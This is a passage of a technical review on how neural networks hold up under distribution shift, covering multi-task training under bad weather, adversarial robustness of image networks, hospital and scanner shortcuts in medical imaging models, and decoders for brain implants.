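|---|---|---|
| Clean only | −9.8% | −11.5% |
| Clean and altered | 0 (reference) | −2.6% |

Only the first row tests a shift, because those networks were trained without any bad weather. The multi-task network did slightly worse than the separate ones on all four tasks, so sharing an encoder evidently doesn't guarantee robustness. This result disagrees with the driving experiment, but the tasks, encoder and weather all differed between the two, so the cause is unclear.

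Shaffee and Reda's own method keeps the shared encoder and adds a small network that recognises the type of weather. This network selects the compact set of changes to the encoder's weights that the researchers had trained for that weather. The best version scored 2.8% above the reference. This result is useful for conditions an engineer can anticipate, but it does not test unfamiliar ones, because the same types of weather appeared in training.

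A mixture of rain and fog came closer to such a test, because each set of changes was trained mainly for one type of weather. Here the method did 44.4% better than the separate networks. Part of that gain came from the failure of one of those networks, whose error in estimating surface direction was 105.9, compared with about 19 for the new method. The average gain on the other three tasks was about 32%.

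The benefit seems to come from specialising by weather rather than from learning several tasks. When the researchers added their weather selection to a different design, the single-task version scored 0.6% above the reference and the multi-task version scored 1.4% below it.

### Why balancing gradients is not enough

Methods such as PCGrad reduce conflicts between the tasks' gradients. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026) argue in *CORE-MTL* that this can't fix the failures of multi-task training, because balancing the gradients doesn't stop the encoder from mixing useful information with irrelevant details such as lighting. All the tasks may come to rely on the same misleading shortcut, in which case their gradients don't conflict.

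Their theorem concerns a linear model in which the encoder mixes useful factors with irrelevant ones by rotating them through an angle ψ. If only the irrelevant factors change in the new data, there is some task and some shift for which

increase in error ≥ c · sin²ψ · (size of the change in the irrelevant factors' covariance)

where c is a positive constant. For example, let a feature combine shape s and lighting r as s·cos ψ + r·sin ψ, and let the head use this feature as its estimate of s. With ψ = 30°, sin²ψ is 0.25. If the variance of the lighting rises from 1 to 5, the squared error rises by 0.25 × 4 = 1. With ψ = 0 it doesn't rise at all.

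The theorem shows only that performance will be worse on some task. A rotation loses no information, so a head that receives all the features could learn to reverse it with enough training data.

The experiments support the argument for one shift but not for another. Wu and colleagues trained networks to segment scenes and estimate depth in images from the video game GTA5, then tested them on photographs of real streets. On the game images, equal weights and three balancing methods (GradNorm, PCGrad and FairGrad) all gave segmentation scores between 65.9 and 66.7. On the real streets, equal weights scored 54.1, GradNorm 52.3, PCGrad 50.5 and FairGrad 49.2. But when the shift was synthetic corruption of street photographs, GradNorm and PCGrad did slightly better than equal weights.

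Wu and colleagues' alternative divides the encoder's output into two parts and lets the heads use only the first. A decoder reconstructs the image from both parts, which encourages the second to hold information that isn't needed for the tasks. During training, the method also combines the first part of one image with a random second part, decodes the result into a new image and requires the heads to produce the same outputs as for the original image. On real streets, the method scored 54.4 for segmentation, hardly better than equal weights, but its depth error was 27% lower. On corrupted photographs, it scored 61.0, compared with 58.3 for equal weights.

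The main comparison on shifted data does not include a single-task network, so it shows which multi-task training method works best but not whether multi-task training beats single-task training.

### Negative transfer between metal properties

Joint training can lower accuracy even on inputs similar to the training data. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (Kang, 2025) describes networks trained to predict three properties of an alloy from its composition: electrical resistivity, hardness, and whether it can form a glass-like solid instead of a crystal. All three depend on atomic properties, so they seem like good candidates for a shared encoder. Kang split the alloys at random into training and test sets, so the experiment tests the effect of joint training but not how the networks handle unfamiliar alloys.

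Separate networks explained 89.7% of the variance in resistivity and 83.2% of the variance in hardness. With a shared encoder, these figures fell to 84.2% and 72.4%. A version that also learned how strongly the tasks were related did similarly on resistivity but worse on hardness, at 69.4%.

The same version found 72% of the glass-forming alloys, compared with 62% for a separate network. Kang recommends multi-task training for such screening, where missing a candidate is a serious error. However, the AUROC fell slightly, from 0.923 to 0.912, so the network was no better at ranking glass-forming alloys above others. It may have found more of them mainly by labelling more alloys as glass-forming, and a developer could get the same effect by lowering the separate network's threshold.

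Hardness probably suffered most because it had so little data. Only 800 alloys had measured hardness, while 52,388 had measured resistivity. Kang gave each hardness example 65 times as much weight to compensate, but this was not enough. Kang also blames conflicting gradients, because resistivity and hardness depend on composition in different ways. The evidence is mixed. The gradients were typically 66° to 75° apart, and at any angle below 90° a step that helps one task also helps the other a little. But PCGrad, which acts only at angles above 90°, raised the variance explained for hardness to 85.5%, more than the separate network achieved. The gradients must therefore have conflicted in some training steps.

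### Deliberate attacks

Researchers have also asked whether training on extra tasks makes networks harder to attack. This differs from robustness to natural shifts such as nightfall, because an attacker searches for the small change to an image that most increases the network's loss, whereas nightfall changes the image in ways unrelated to the network's weaknesses.

Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, give a theoretical reason to expect a benefit. An attacker who wants to disrupt M tasks at once has to follow the average of their gradients, and these partly cancel. If every pair of gradients has correlation ρ, vulnerability is proportional to

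√((1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M)

With four unrelated tasks, this is half the value for one task. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 79%.

The formula doesn't cover an attack on a single task, so the researchers tested that case by experiment. They trained networks on 110 pairings of a main task with an extra one, using photographs of indoor scenes. Under attack, 90 of the 110 did better on the main task than a network trained on that task alone, with an average relative improvement of 10%. The absolute benefit could be small. On street scenes, a strong attack lowered one network's segmentation score from 48.6 to 10.2, and lowered the score of a network that had also learned to reconstruct the image from 49.6 to 11.2.

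Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, repeated the test with 935 combinations of tasks. They confirmed that extra tasks help against attacks that limit the total change to the image. When the limit applied to each pixel instead, extra tasks did not reliably help, particularly when that limit was above 4 of 255 brightness levels. Mao and colleagues had set the limit at 4 for their 110 pairings, so the two sets of results are largely compatible. With larger encoders, 80% of the two-task networks were more vulnerable to an attack on one task than their single-task counterparts.

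Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that the choice of tasks matters more than their number. In their tests, reducing the weight of easily attacked tasks seemed to help against a standard attack, but the advantage disappeared under stronger attacks, including one that took the weights into account. Later, *GAT* (2023) reported that combining extra tasks with training on attacked images raised the AUROC on attacked chest X-rays from 50%, which is chance, to 83%.

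These results are weak evidence about performance on night photographs, since Taori and colleagues found that robustness to attacks poorly predicted robustness on ImageNetV2.

### Extra tasks without extra labels

Some extra tasks don't need people to label the data because a computer can generate the answers. In *Improving out-of-distribution generalization via multi-task self-supervised pretraining*, Albuquerque, Naik and colleagues (2020) pre-trained a small network on ImageNet photographs without using the labels. They trained it to recognise how far a photograph had been rotated, reproduce the output of a filter that highlights edges, and predict which group of similar images a photograph belonged to. They then fine-tuned the network on three of the four styles in PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and tested it on the fourth.

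Pre-training on all three tasks gave an average accuracy of 69.3%, compared with 66.0% for rotation alone and 67.3% for ordinary pre-training with labels. On sketches, accuracy was 63.9% with all three tasks and 55.6% with ordinary pre-training. But on VLCS, a collection of photographs from four sources, ordinary pre-training did better than every combination of the tasks, and using all three did slightly worse than grouping alone.

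These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose which version of the network to keep from each training run by its accuracy on the test style. When they chose using only the three training styles, the three-task network's accuracy on PACS fell from 69.3% to 65.2%. The experiment is also only a partial test of joint training, because the network learned the tasks one after another in every combination that included grouping. It learned only rotation and edges jointly, and that combination scored 66.1%, almost the same as rotation alone.

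Xie and colleagues, whose linear theorem predicts that auxiliary outputs help under covariate shift, tested this prediction on three deep networks. The first classified faces as male or female, using other facial attributes as auxiliary information, and the researchers held out pictures of people in hats. The second recognised cropland in satellite images from American states outside its training data, using location and vegetation readings. The third used climate data and classified types of land in Africa after training on labels from other continents. The table shows percentage accuracy on familiar and shifted data.

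| Use of the auxiliary information | Faces | Cropland | Land types |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5 / 72.6 | 94.5 / 90.3 | 75.9 / 58.3 |
| As an extra input | 92.4 / 77.4 | 95.3 / 84.2 | 76.6 / 54.8 |
| As an extra task in pre-training | 94.0 / 77.7 | 95.1 / 91.6 | 72.5 / 61.0 |
| In-N-Out, which combines both | 93.4 / 79.4 | 95.5 / 91.9 | 77.4 / 61.5 |

As the theory predicts, the extra task raised accuracy on shifted data every time, while the extra input lowered it in both satellite experiments. In the land-type experiment, the extra task lowered accuracy on familiar data by more than three points. In-N-Out recovered this loss by also learning from labels produced by the model given the extra input.

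In these experiments the encoder had also pre-trained on unlabelled examples from the new setting. To test how much this mattered, the researchers repeated the land experiment with a fixed number of unlabelled examples. Accuracy in Africa was 57.7% when all of them came from other continents, which was no better than without the extra task, and 59.3% when all came from Africa. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, but the result suggests that predicting the climate helps mainly when the encoder trains on African data. A developer with no recordings from the new setting may therefore gain little from an extra task.

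### Tasks or extra labels?

Extra tasks usually bring extra information, so a gain may come from that information rather than from learning several things at once. In the driving experiment, every network learned from the same 5,000 frames, so extra pictures can't explain the gain. But the three-task network had three kinds of label for every frame, and the instance segmentation labels contain much of what semantic segmentation needs, such as the outlines of cars.

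A fair control would put the same labelling effort into the main task alone, by giving a single-task network more segmented frames. Sun and colleagues come closest to this in their main experiments. They trained a network of the same design only on semantic segmentation, using 20,000 larger frames. It averaged about 63 under the six new conditions, far above the three-task network's 42.7. They warn against comparing the two directly because the image sizes differ. Image size may well matter more than the number of frames here, since in another of their tests, without any shift, using fifty times as many frames from the same drives barely changed the segmentation score.

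A network trained on an unrelated extra task would be another useful control. If it improved as much as a network trained on a related extra task, the benefit would come from a general reduction in overfitting, not from shared features.

Millinghoffer, Bolgár and Antal (2026), in *Characterization of Transfer Using Multi-task Learning Curves*, propose separating the effects by varying the amount of data for each task. Their networks predict whether chemical compounds act on each of 244 proteins. They model performance on one protein as

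performance = c − exp(b − a·n − a′·n′)

where n is the number of labels for that protein, n′ is the number for all the others, and c is the best achievable performance. The ratio a′/a shows how much a label for another task is worth. If a is 0.002 and a′ is 0.0001, twenty labels for other proteins are worth one for the protein of interest, and a negative a′ means negative transfer. The researchers also put compounds with the same chemical core entirely in either the training or the test set, because a random division makes results look too good. Their curves therefore describe performance on compounds with unfamiliar cores, a mild form of shift.

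Such an exchange rate would help a developer decide what to label. A simulator supplies every label without manual labeling, but real data are much less complete. KITTI, a set of real driving recordings, has depth measurements for 93,000 frames, semantic segmentation for 200 and optical flow for 389. Training doesn't require every label on every example, since the loss can skip the missing ones, as Kang's did, but the tasks with few labels are then the most at risk of negative transfer.

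Choosing the weights also takes repeated training runs, and methods that adjust gradients automatically can be slow. When Wu and colleagues trained networks to recognise 40 facial attributes, one pass through the data took 94 seconds with equal weights, 300 with their own method and 2,806 with PCGrad. Accuracy was between 91.3% and 91.8% for all three.

Shaffee and Reda's plain multi-task network had 29.5 million weights, compared with 112.6 million for the four separate networks, and needed less than a third of the computation to run. However, the four tasks had to share the capacity of one encoder, which may explain some of the lost accuracy. If only one task matters, the developer can discard the other heads after training, so the extra tasks add no computation when the network is used.

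## Records from hospitals and brain implants

In most of the trials so far, researchers chose or built the shift. A hospital that installs a trained model can't choose how its patients and scanners differ from those that produced the training data. For a person with a brain implant, new differences can appear every day.

### A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

In a classic hospital study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or both. The network trained on both had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

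Much of the network's 0.931 came from telling the two hospitals apart. In the Mount Sinai data, 34.2% of X-rays were labeled as having pneumonia, compared with 1.2% in the NIH data, so a model that ranked X-rays by hospital alone scored 0.861. Knowing the hospital doesn't help when all the X-rays come from the same one, and the network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH X-rays alone. Its score in Indiana was no worse than either of these scores. It was also higher than the Indiana scores of networks trained only on NIH data (0.725) or only on Mount Sinai data (0.756), although Indiana had just 39 X-rays with pneumonia and the uncertainty ranges overlap.

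Another network, trained to identify the hospital, correctly classified more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. One cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right, but most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify its source. Even within Mount Sinai, a network correctly classified every portable X-ray as coming from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. The researchers later found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed.

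To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, they built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC on the two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
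| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the network did better on patients from the hospitals it was trained on but tended to do worse on patients from Indiana. The hospital was a spurious feature, and using it raised the network's score on an ordinary test with held-out patients.

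Zech and colleagues pre-trained their networks on ImageNet and trained them to predict nine diagnoses at once. Neither transfer learning nor multi-task training stopped the networks from using the hospital as a cue. The study did not test networks trained without these methods, so the methods may have helped a little.

### Pathology encoders that reveal the medical centre

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue. Developers now pre-train large encoders on scans of these slices and add small heads for particular diagnoses. These encoders learn from far more varied medical images than the pneumonia networks did, so one might expect them to be less affected by which hospital a scan came from.

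It still mattered a great deal in ten encoders that de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. They took small patches of tissue from patients with five types of cancer, each in a different organ, at five medical centres. For every patch they found the 50 patches with the most similar features, then calculated

robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

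with both numbers added up over all patches. If 30 of the 50 neighbours typically share the cancer type and 40 share the centre, the index is 0.75. Only one encoder, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. The lowest score that the researchers discuss is 0.74, for Phikon-v2. A linear classifier on Phikon-v2's features named the centre correctly 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83% of the time.

An encoder could record the centre without harming the diagnosis if the head ignored it. The researchers therefore examined the mistakes of a classifier that gives each patch the most common label among its nearest neighbours, and checked where the misleading neighbours came from. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones came from the patch's own centre, compared with the one in five expected by chance. The classifier was labelling colon tissue as breast tissue because it looked like breast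 tissue from the same centre. A trained head might rely less on the centre, because it can learn to ignore part of the features and this classifier cannot.

*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 20 encoders with a benchmark called PathoROB, which uses a version of the index with a maximum of 1. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and encoders with more training data tended to be more robust. Accuracy still fell from one centre to another after both standardising the stain colours and correcting the features for differences between centres.

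Making the encoder larger seems to help less. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, found that twelve pathology encoders withstood realistic image changes better than older convolutional networks, but that the mid-sized encoders did as well as the largest. The better encoders are easy to identify. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) ranked 20 encoders on three benchmarks and got nearly the same order each time, with a correlation of about 0.90.

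### Removing the signature

Developers can also fine-tune the encoder itself so that its features depend less on the scanner and the stain. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten encoders this way and raised their average PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87.

Their most informative result concerns Phikon-v2 and lymph-node tissue from five Dutch centres. Before fine-tuning, the features formed clusters unrelated to whether the tissue contained cancer. Patches from the three centres that used the same model of scanner formed one cluster, while the other two centres each had their own scanner and their own cluster. This suggests that the scanner mattered more than other differences between the hospitals, though five centres are too few to be sure. After fine-tuning, patches from different centres mixed together, and the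 main division was between cancerous and normal tissue. None of these centres had supplied data for the fine-tuning, so the improvement carried over to new centres.

The effect on practical tasks was much smaller. The paper's abstract gives an average performance gain of 43%, but that figure is based on the encoders' rankings. The underlying scores rose by about 3%. The average correlation for predicting gene activity from images rose from 0.398 to 0.411, and the average score on 63 slide-level tasks, such as grading tumours, rose from 54.9 to 56.6. Filiot works at Waiv, the company that released two of the fine-tuned encoders.

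The fine-tuning in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (November 2026) also raised the index of every encoder, by between 0.048 and 0.366. The scores levelled off near 0.9, so the encoders that started lowest gained most. On one of the three PathoROB datasets, a patch's neighbours belonged to the same class slightly less often after fine-tuning.

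In pathology, *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* tested an ensemble that combined the predictions of two encoders trained on different patients. The ensemble beat the individual models in 55% of tasks, which fits the idea that separately trained encoders learn different useful features. On the remaining tasks, one encoder alone did at least as well.

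### Recent tests at other hospitals

An ensemble can lose as much performance at a new hospital as a single network. *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a study in the *Journal of Future Artificial Intelligence and Technologies* of a system that estimates risk in pregnancy from measurements such as age, blood pressure and blood glucose. The system combines a random forest, gradient boosting and a support vector machine. None of these is a neural network, so the study is evidence about ensembles but not encoders.

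The system's AUROC was 0.964 on its original, Asian data and 0.865 on 382 records from three hospitals in southwestern Nigeria. With a threshold that correctly cleared 80% of the women who were not at high risk, it caught 95.7% of the high-risk women in the original data and 74.5% in Nigeria. The average gap between predicted and actual risk grew from 4.5 percentage points to 23.4. In the third of the Nigerian records with the highest blood glucose, the AUROC was 0.581, and the system wrongly flagged two-thirds of the women who were not at high risk. That group contains fewer than 130 records, and the uncertainty range for its AUROC is 0.430 to 0.732.

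Averaging several models did not protect this system. Logistic regression, a single simple model, held up better in Nigeria, and so did models that the researchers recalibrated. The training data also made a large difference. Models trained on one public dataset scored 0.920 in Nigeria, while those trained on another scored 0.816.

Domain generalization methods train a model on data from several sources and are meant to capture what the sources have in common, so that the model also works on new ones. *AI Domain Generalization Improves Cross-Scanner Accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study in the *Journal of Imaging Informatics in Medicine* that tested six such methods. In grading prostate cancer on MRI images from unfamiliar scanners, ordinary training had an AUROC of 0.613 and the best method, Fish, had 0.678. Fish favours weight changes that reduce the error on several sources at once.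 The gain was statistically significant, but 0.678 is still a poor score, and a hospital should expect a somewhat smaller gain because Fish was picked as the best of six methods after the results were known.

MRI is probably the hardest case. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) found that networks almost always did worse on a different scanner. The average drop in performance was large for MRI, moderate for X-rays and quite small for CT. The paper attributes this difference to CT systems being more standardised. CT scanners measure density on a common scale, whereas the brightness of an MRI image depends on the machine and its settings.

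Correcting inputs before they reach the encoder sometimes helps. *BreastMammo and DenseMammo* (2026) adjusted the distribution of brightness within the breast so that mammograms from different manufacturers' machines matched. On two outside datasets, this worked better than more elaborate domain generalization methods.

Some models lose little performance on data from other institutions. In *A comprehensive framework for multi-class prostate cancer classification using biparametric MRI*, a network that outlines the prostate had an overlap score of 0.971 (out of 1) on its original data and 0.934 at two other institutions. A meta-analysis in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, which Yesil (2026) summarises in *AI Models Miss Brain Metastases Too Often*, pooled 39 studies of classifiers that distinguish two kinds of brain tumour. On patients from other centres, the classifiers caught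 83.8% of tumours of the target kind, down from 88.9%, and correctly ruled out 80.7% of the other kind, down from 83.0%. These classifiers use radiomics, which are measurements of shape and texture computed from the scan, and many radiomics models have no learned encoder.

### How much of the loss comes from the shift

When a model does worse at a second hospital, the drop seldom has a single cause. In *Interpretable Prostate Cancer Detection using a Small Cohort of MRI Images* (2026), every neural network fell to near chance on an outside dataset. That dataset differed in its scanners, imaging protocols, file formats, image preparation and definition of a positive case. An older method with hand-designed features had an AUROC of 0.277 there. Chance is 0.5, so something in the new data was causing the method to score positive cases lower than negative ones more often than not.

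Accuracy can also fall without a change of hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a network that detected COVID-19 on X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.76 on one dataset and 0.67 on a second from the same institution, collected over a period that overlapped with the first but ended almost a year later. They re-split the first dataset 200 times to find out how much performance depended on which patients were in the training set.

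In other cases the model's internal score is inflated, so it will appear to lose accuracy at the next hospital even if nothing there is different. Becker, Neidert and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Cross-Validation Reveals Performance Inflation in MRI Radiomics for Early Mortality Prediction*, found that a common way of testing radiomics models overstates accuracy by up to 27%, because information from the test patients leaks into the choice of model.

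Selective publication probably biases the estimated loss the other way, by hiding models that failed. *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic* cites direct evidence of a bias towards positive results in radiomics, and an analysis of heart studies whose results were lopsided in a way that often indicates missing negative findings. If researchers tend not to publish when their model fails on external data, the five-point loss in the brain-tumour meta-analysis understates the true loss. The pooled internal and external figures may also come from different groups of studies, in which case the difference between them doesn't measure the loss of any particular model.

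Researchers can use better controls without adding a new hospital. They can scan one slide on several machines, which keeps the tissue and patient the same, or deliberately vary the training data, as Zech and colleagues did. Both methods reveal more about the cause of a failure than another pair of internal and external scores.

### Why decoders for brain implants degrade

A brain implant for movement or speech records the activity of neurons through an array of electrodes, and a decoder turns that activity into cursor movements or words. The electrodes can shift slightly in the tissue, so an electrode may stop recording one neuron and start recording another. Scar tissue can weaken the signal. Neurons' firing rates also vary from day to day, for instance with tiredness or attention.

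Take a decoder with two electrodes, whose neurons fire r₁ and r₂ times per second:

speed to the right = 0.5 × (r₁ − 20) − 0.5 × (r₂ − 20)

On the day of training, both neurons fire 20 times per second at rest. When the user tries to move right, the rates become 30 and 10, and the cursor moves at a speed of 10. If the first neuron's resting rate has risen to 26 by the following week, the cursor drifts right at a speed of 3 while the user is trying to keep it still. If the first electrode instead records a different neuron, one that fires most during leftward movement, an attempt to move right gives rates of 10 and 10, and the cursor doesn't move.

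This is a concept shift, because the same firing rates now correspond to a different intention. A decoder that uses only the rates at one moment cannot decode them correctly on both days. It also needs information about which day's relation applies, either from the surrounding activity or from new training examples.

In 2024 Tsam Kiu Pun and colleagues published records from two people with paralysis who had controlled a cursor with fixed decoders, one over 142 days and the other over 28. The researchers measured how far the distribution of neural activity had moved from a period of good control. This distance correlated with changes in cursor performance, at 0.93 for one person and 0.72 for the other. Measuring it doesn't require knowing what the user intended, so an implant's software could use it to decide when to ask for recalibration. With only two people, though, it is hard to say how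 well a threshold chosen for one person would work for another.

### Training on many days and many brains

The usual remedy is recalibration, in which the user performs set movements or copies set sentences to provide new labelled data. In a 2016 study with monkeys, David Sussillo and colleagues tried to reduce the need for this by training a recurrent network on months of earlier recordings and on artificially disturbed ones. A recurrent network carries information forward from moment to moment, so it may be able to use recent activity to identify which earlier conditions the present ones resemble.

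The decoder became more robust as the researchers added training data. It kept working under conditions that disabled a Kalman filter, which is a standard decoder. In one test, the researchers cut off the most informative electrodes. That test is a proper experiment because they knew exactly what had changed, but losing an electrode is easier to simulate than an electrode picking up a new neuron.

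Pre-training on several brains is harder, because electrode 5 in one animal has no counterpart in another. In 2023, Mehdi Azabou and colleagues addressed this with POYO, a network that learns a separate vector for each recorded neuron and shares its other weights across recordings. They trained it on 158 sessions from seven monkeys. For a new session, an engineer can freeze the shared weights and fit only the new neurons' vectors, which takes few labelled examples.

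In 2025, Joel Ye and colleagues pre-trained a model on far more data: 2,000 hours of recordings from more than 30 monkeys and people. Pre-training helped on all eight of their decoding tasks and under several kinds of distribution shift. But they doubted that more scale would overcome two limits of the data: electrodes record different neurons in every brain, and most experiments involve the same few repetitive movements.

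Results like these used to be difficult to compare because each laboratory used its own recordings and its own test. The FALCON benchmark, introduced by Karpowicz, Ye and colleagues in 2024, has five shared datasets of arm and finger movements, attempted handwriting and birdsong. Developers train a decoder on recordings from earlier days and submit it for testing on hidden recordings from later days. They may use no data from the later days, a little unlabelled data, or a little labelled data, so the benchmark measures both accuracy and how much recalibration a method needs. However, because it uses stored recordings, it can't capture how users partly correct for errors they see, such as a drifting cursor.

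Another approach lets the decoder keep learning while the person uses it. In 2023 Chaofei Fan and colleagues used a language model to correct the text that a handwriting decoder produced, then trained the decoder on the corrected text as if it were the right answer. One participant used the system over 403 days, with a stable accuracy of 93.84%. The method relies on the decoder already being nearly right. After a sudden large change in the neural signals, the language model might turn garbled letters into a plausible but wrong sentence, and the decoder would then be trained on that sentence.

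### Ensembles that turn brain activity into text

The clearest gains from ensembles on brain recordings come from the Brain-to-Text Benchmark '24. Competitors received recordings from a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly because of the nerve disease ALS, and had to decode the sentences she was trying to say. The score is the word error rate, which is the number of words a decoder gets wrong, omits or adds, divided by the number of words in the correct sentence. The organisers' decoder, a recurrent network, scored about 9.8%, and the winning entry scored 5.8%.

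All three leading entries combined several separately trained decoders, using a language model fine-tuned for this task to produce a final sentence from the decoders' candidates. The organisers concluded that this approach produced the largest improvements, while new network designs had not yet clearly helped. Some of the gain must come from the language model's knowledge of English. The winning team also changed how its decoders represented speech sounds, so the full four-point gain cannot be credited to ensembling alone.

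These figures are weak evidence of how well the ensembles would decode on new days, because the hidden sentences came from recording days that also supplied training sentences. The benefit of using an ensemble may carry over to later days, but if an electrode has picked up a different neuron, the changed signal causes errors in every decoder in the ensemble.

Merging whole sentences also causes a delay, because the language model can't start until the proposed sentences are complete. Delay matters in conversation, and one earlier speech implant took about eight seconds to produce a sentence. In 2025 Kaylo Littlejohn and colleagues reported a decoder that works in steps of 80 milliseconds and produced its first sound within about a second of the attempt to speak. A decoder that starts producing sound this early can't choose among several complete versions of the sentence.

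Systems that use a single network to turn brain activity into text have also improved. Yizi Zhang and colleagues pre-trained an encoder on recordings from people and monkeys and connected it directly to a language model. In late 2025 they reported a word error rate of 10.22%, compared with 24.69% for the previous such system. When paired with a conventional language model instead, the same encoder set records on the 2024 benchmark and its 2025 successor.

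Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues, also in 2025, tested the harder case of days absent from training. During training, they hid an average of more than half of each recording from the network so that it learned to manage with missing signals. They also updated it with one small training step after each sentence. These two changes, along with replacing the recurrent network with a smaller transformer, reduced the word error rate by over 20% relative to the organisers' decoder. The changes also prevented much of the usual decline on new days, in a test that imitated real-time use and with one network instead of many.
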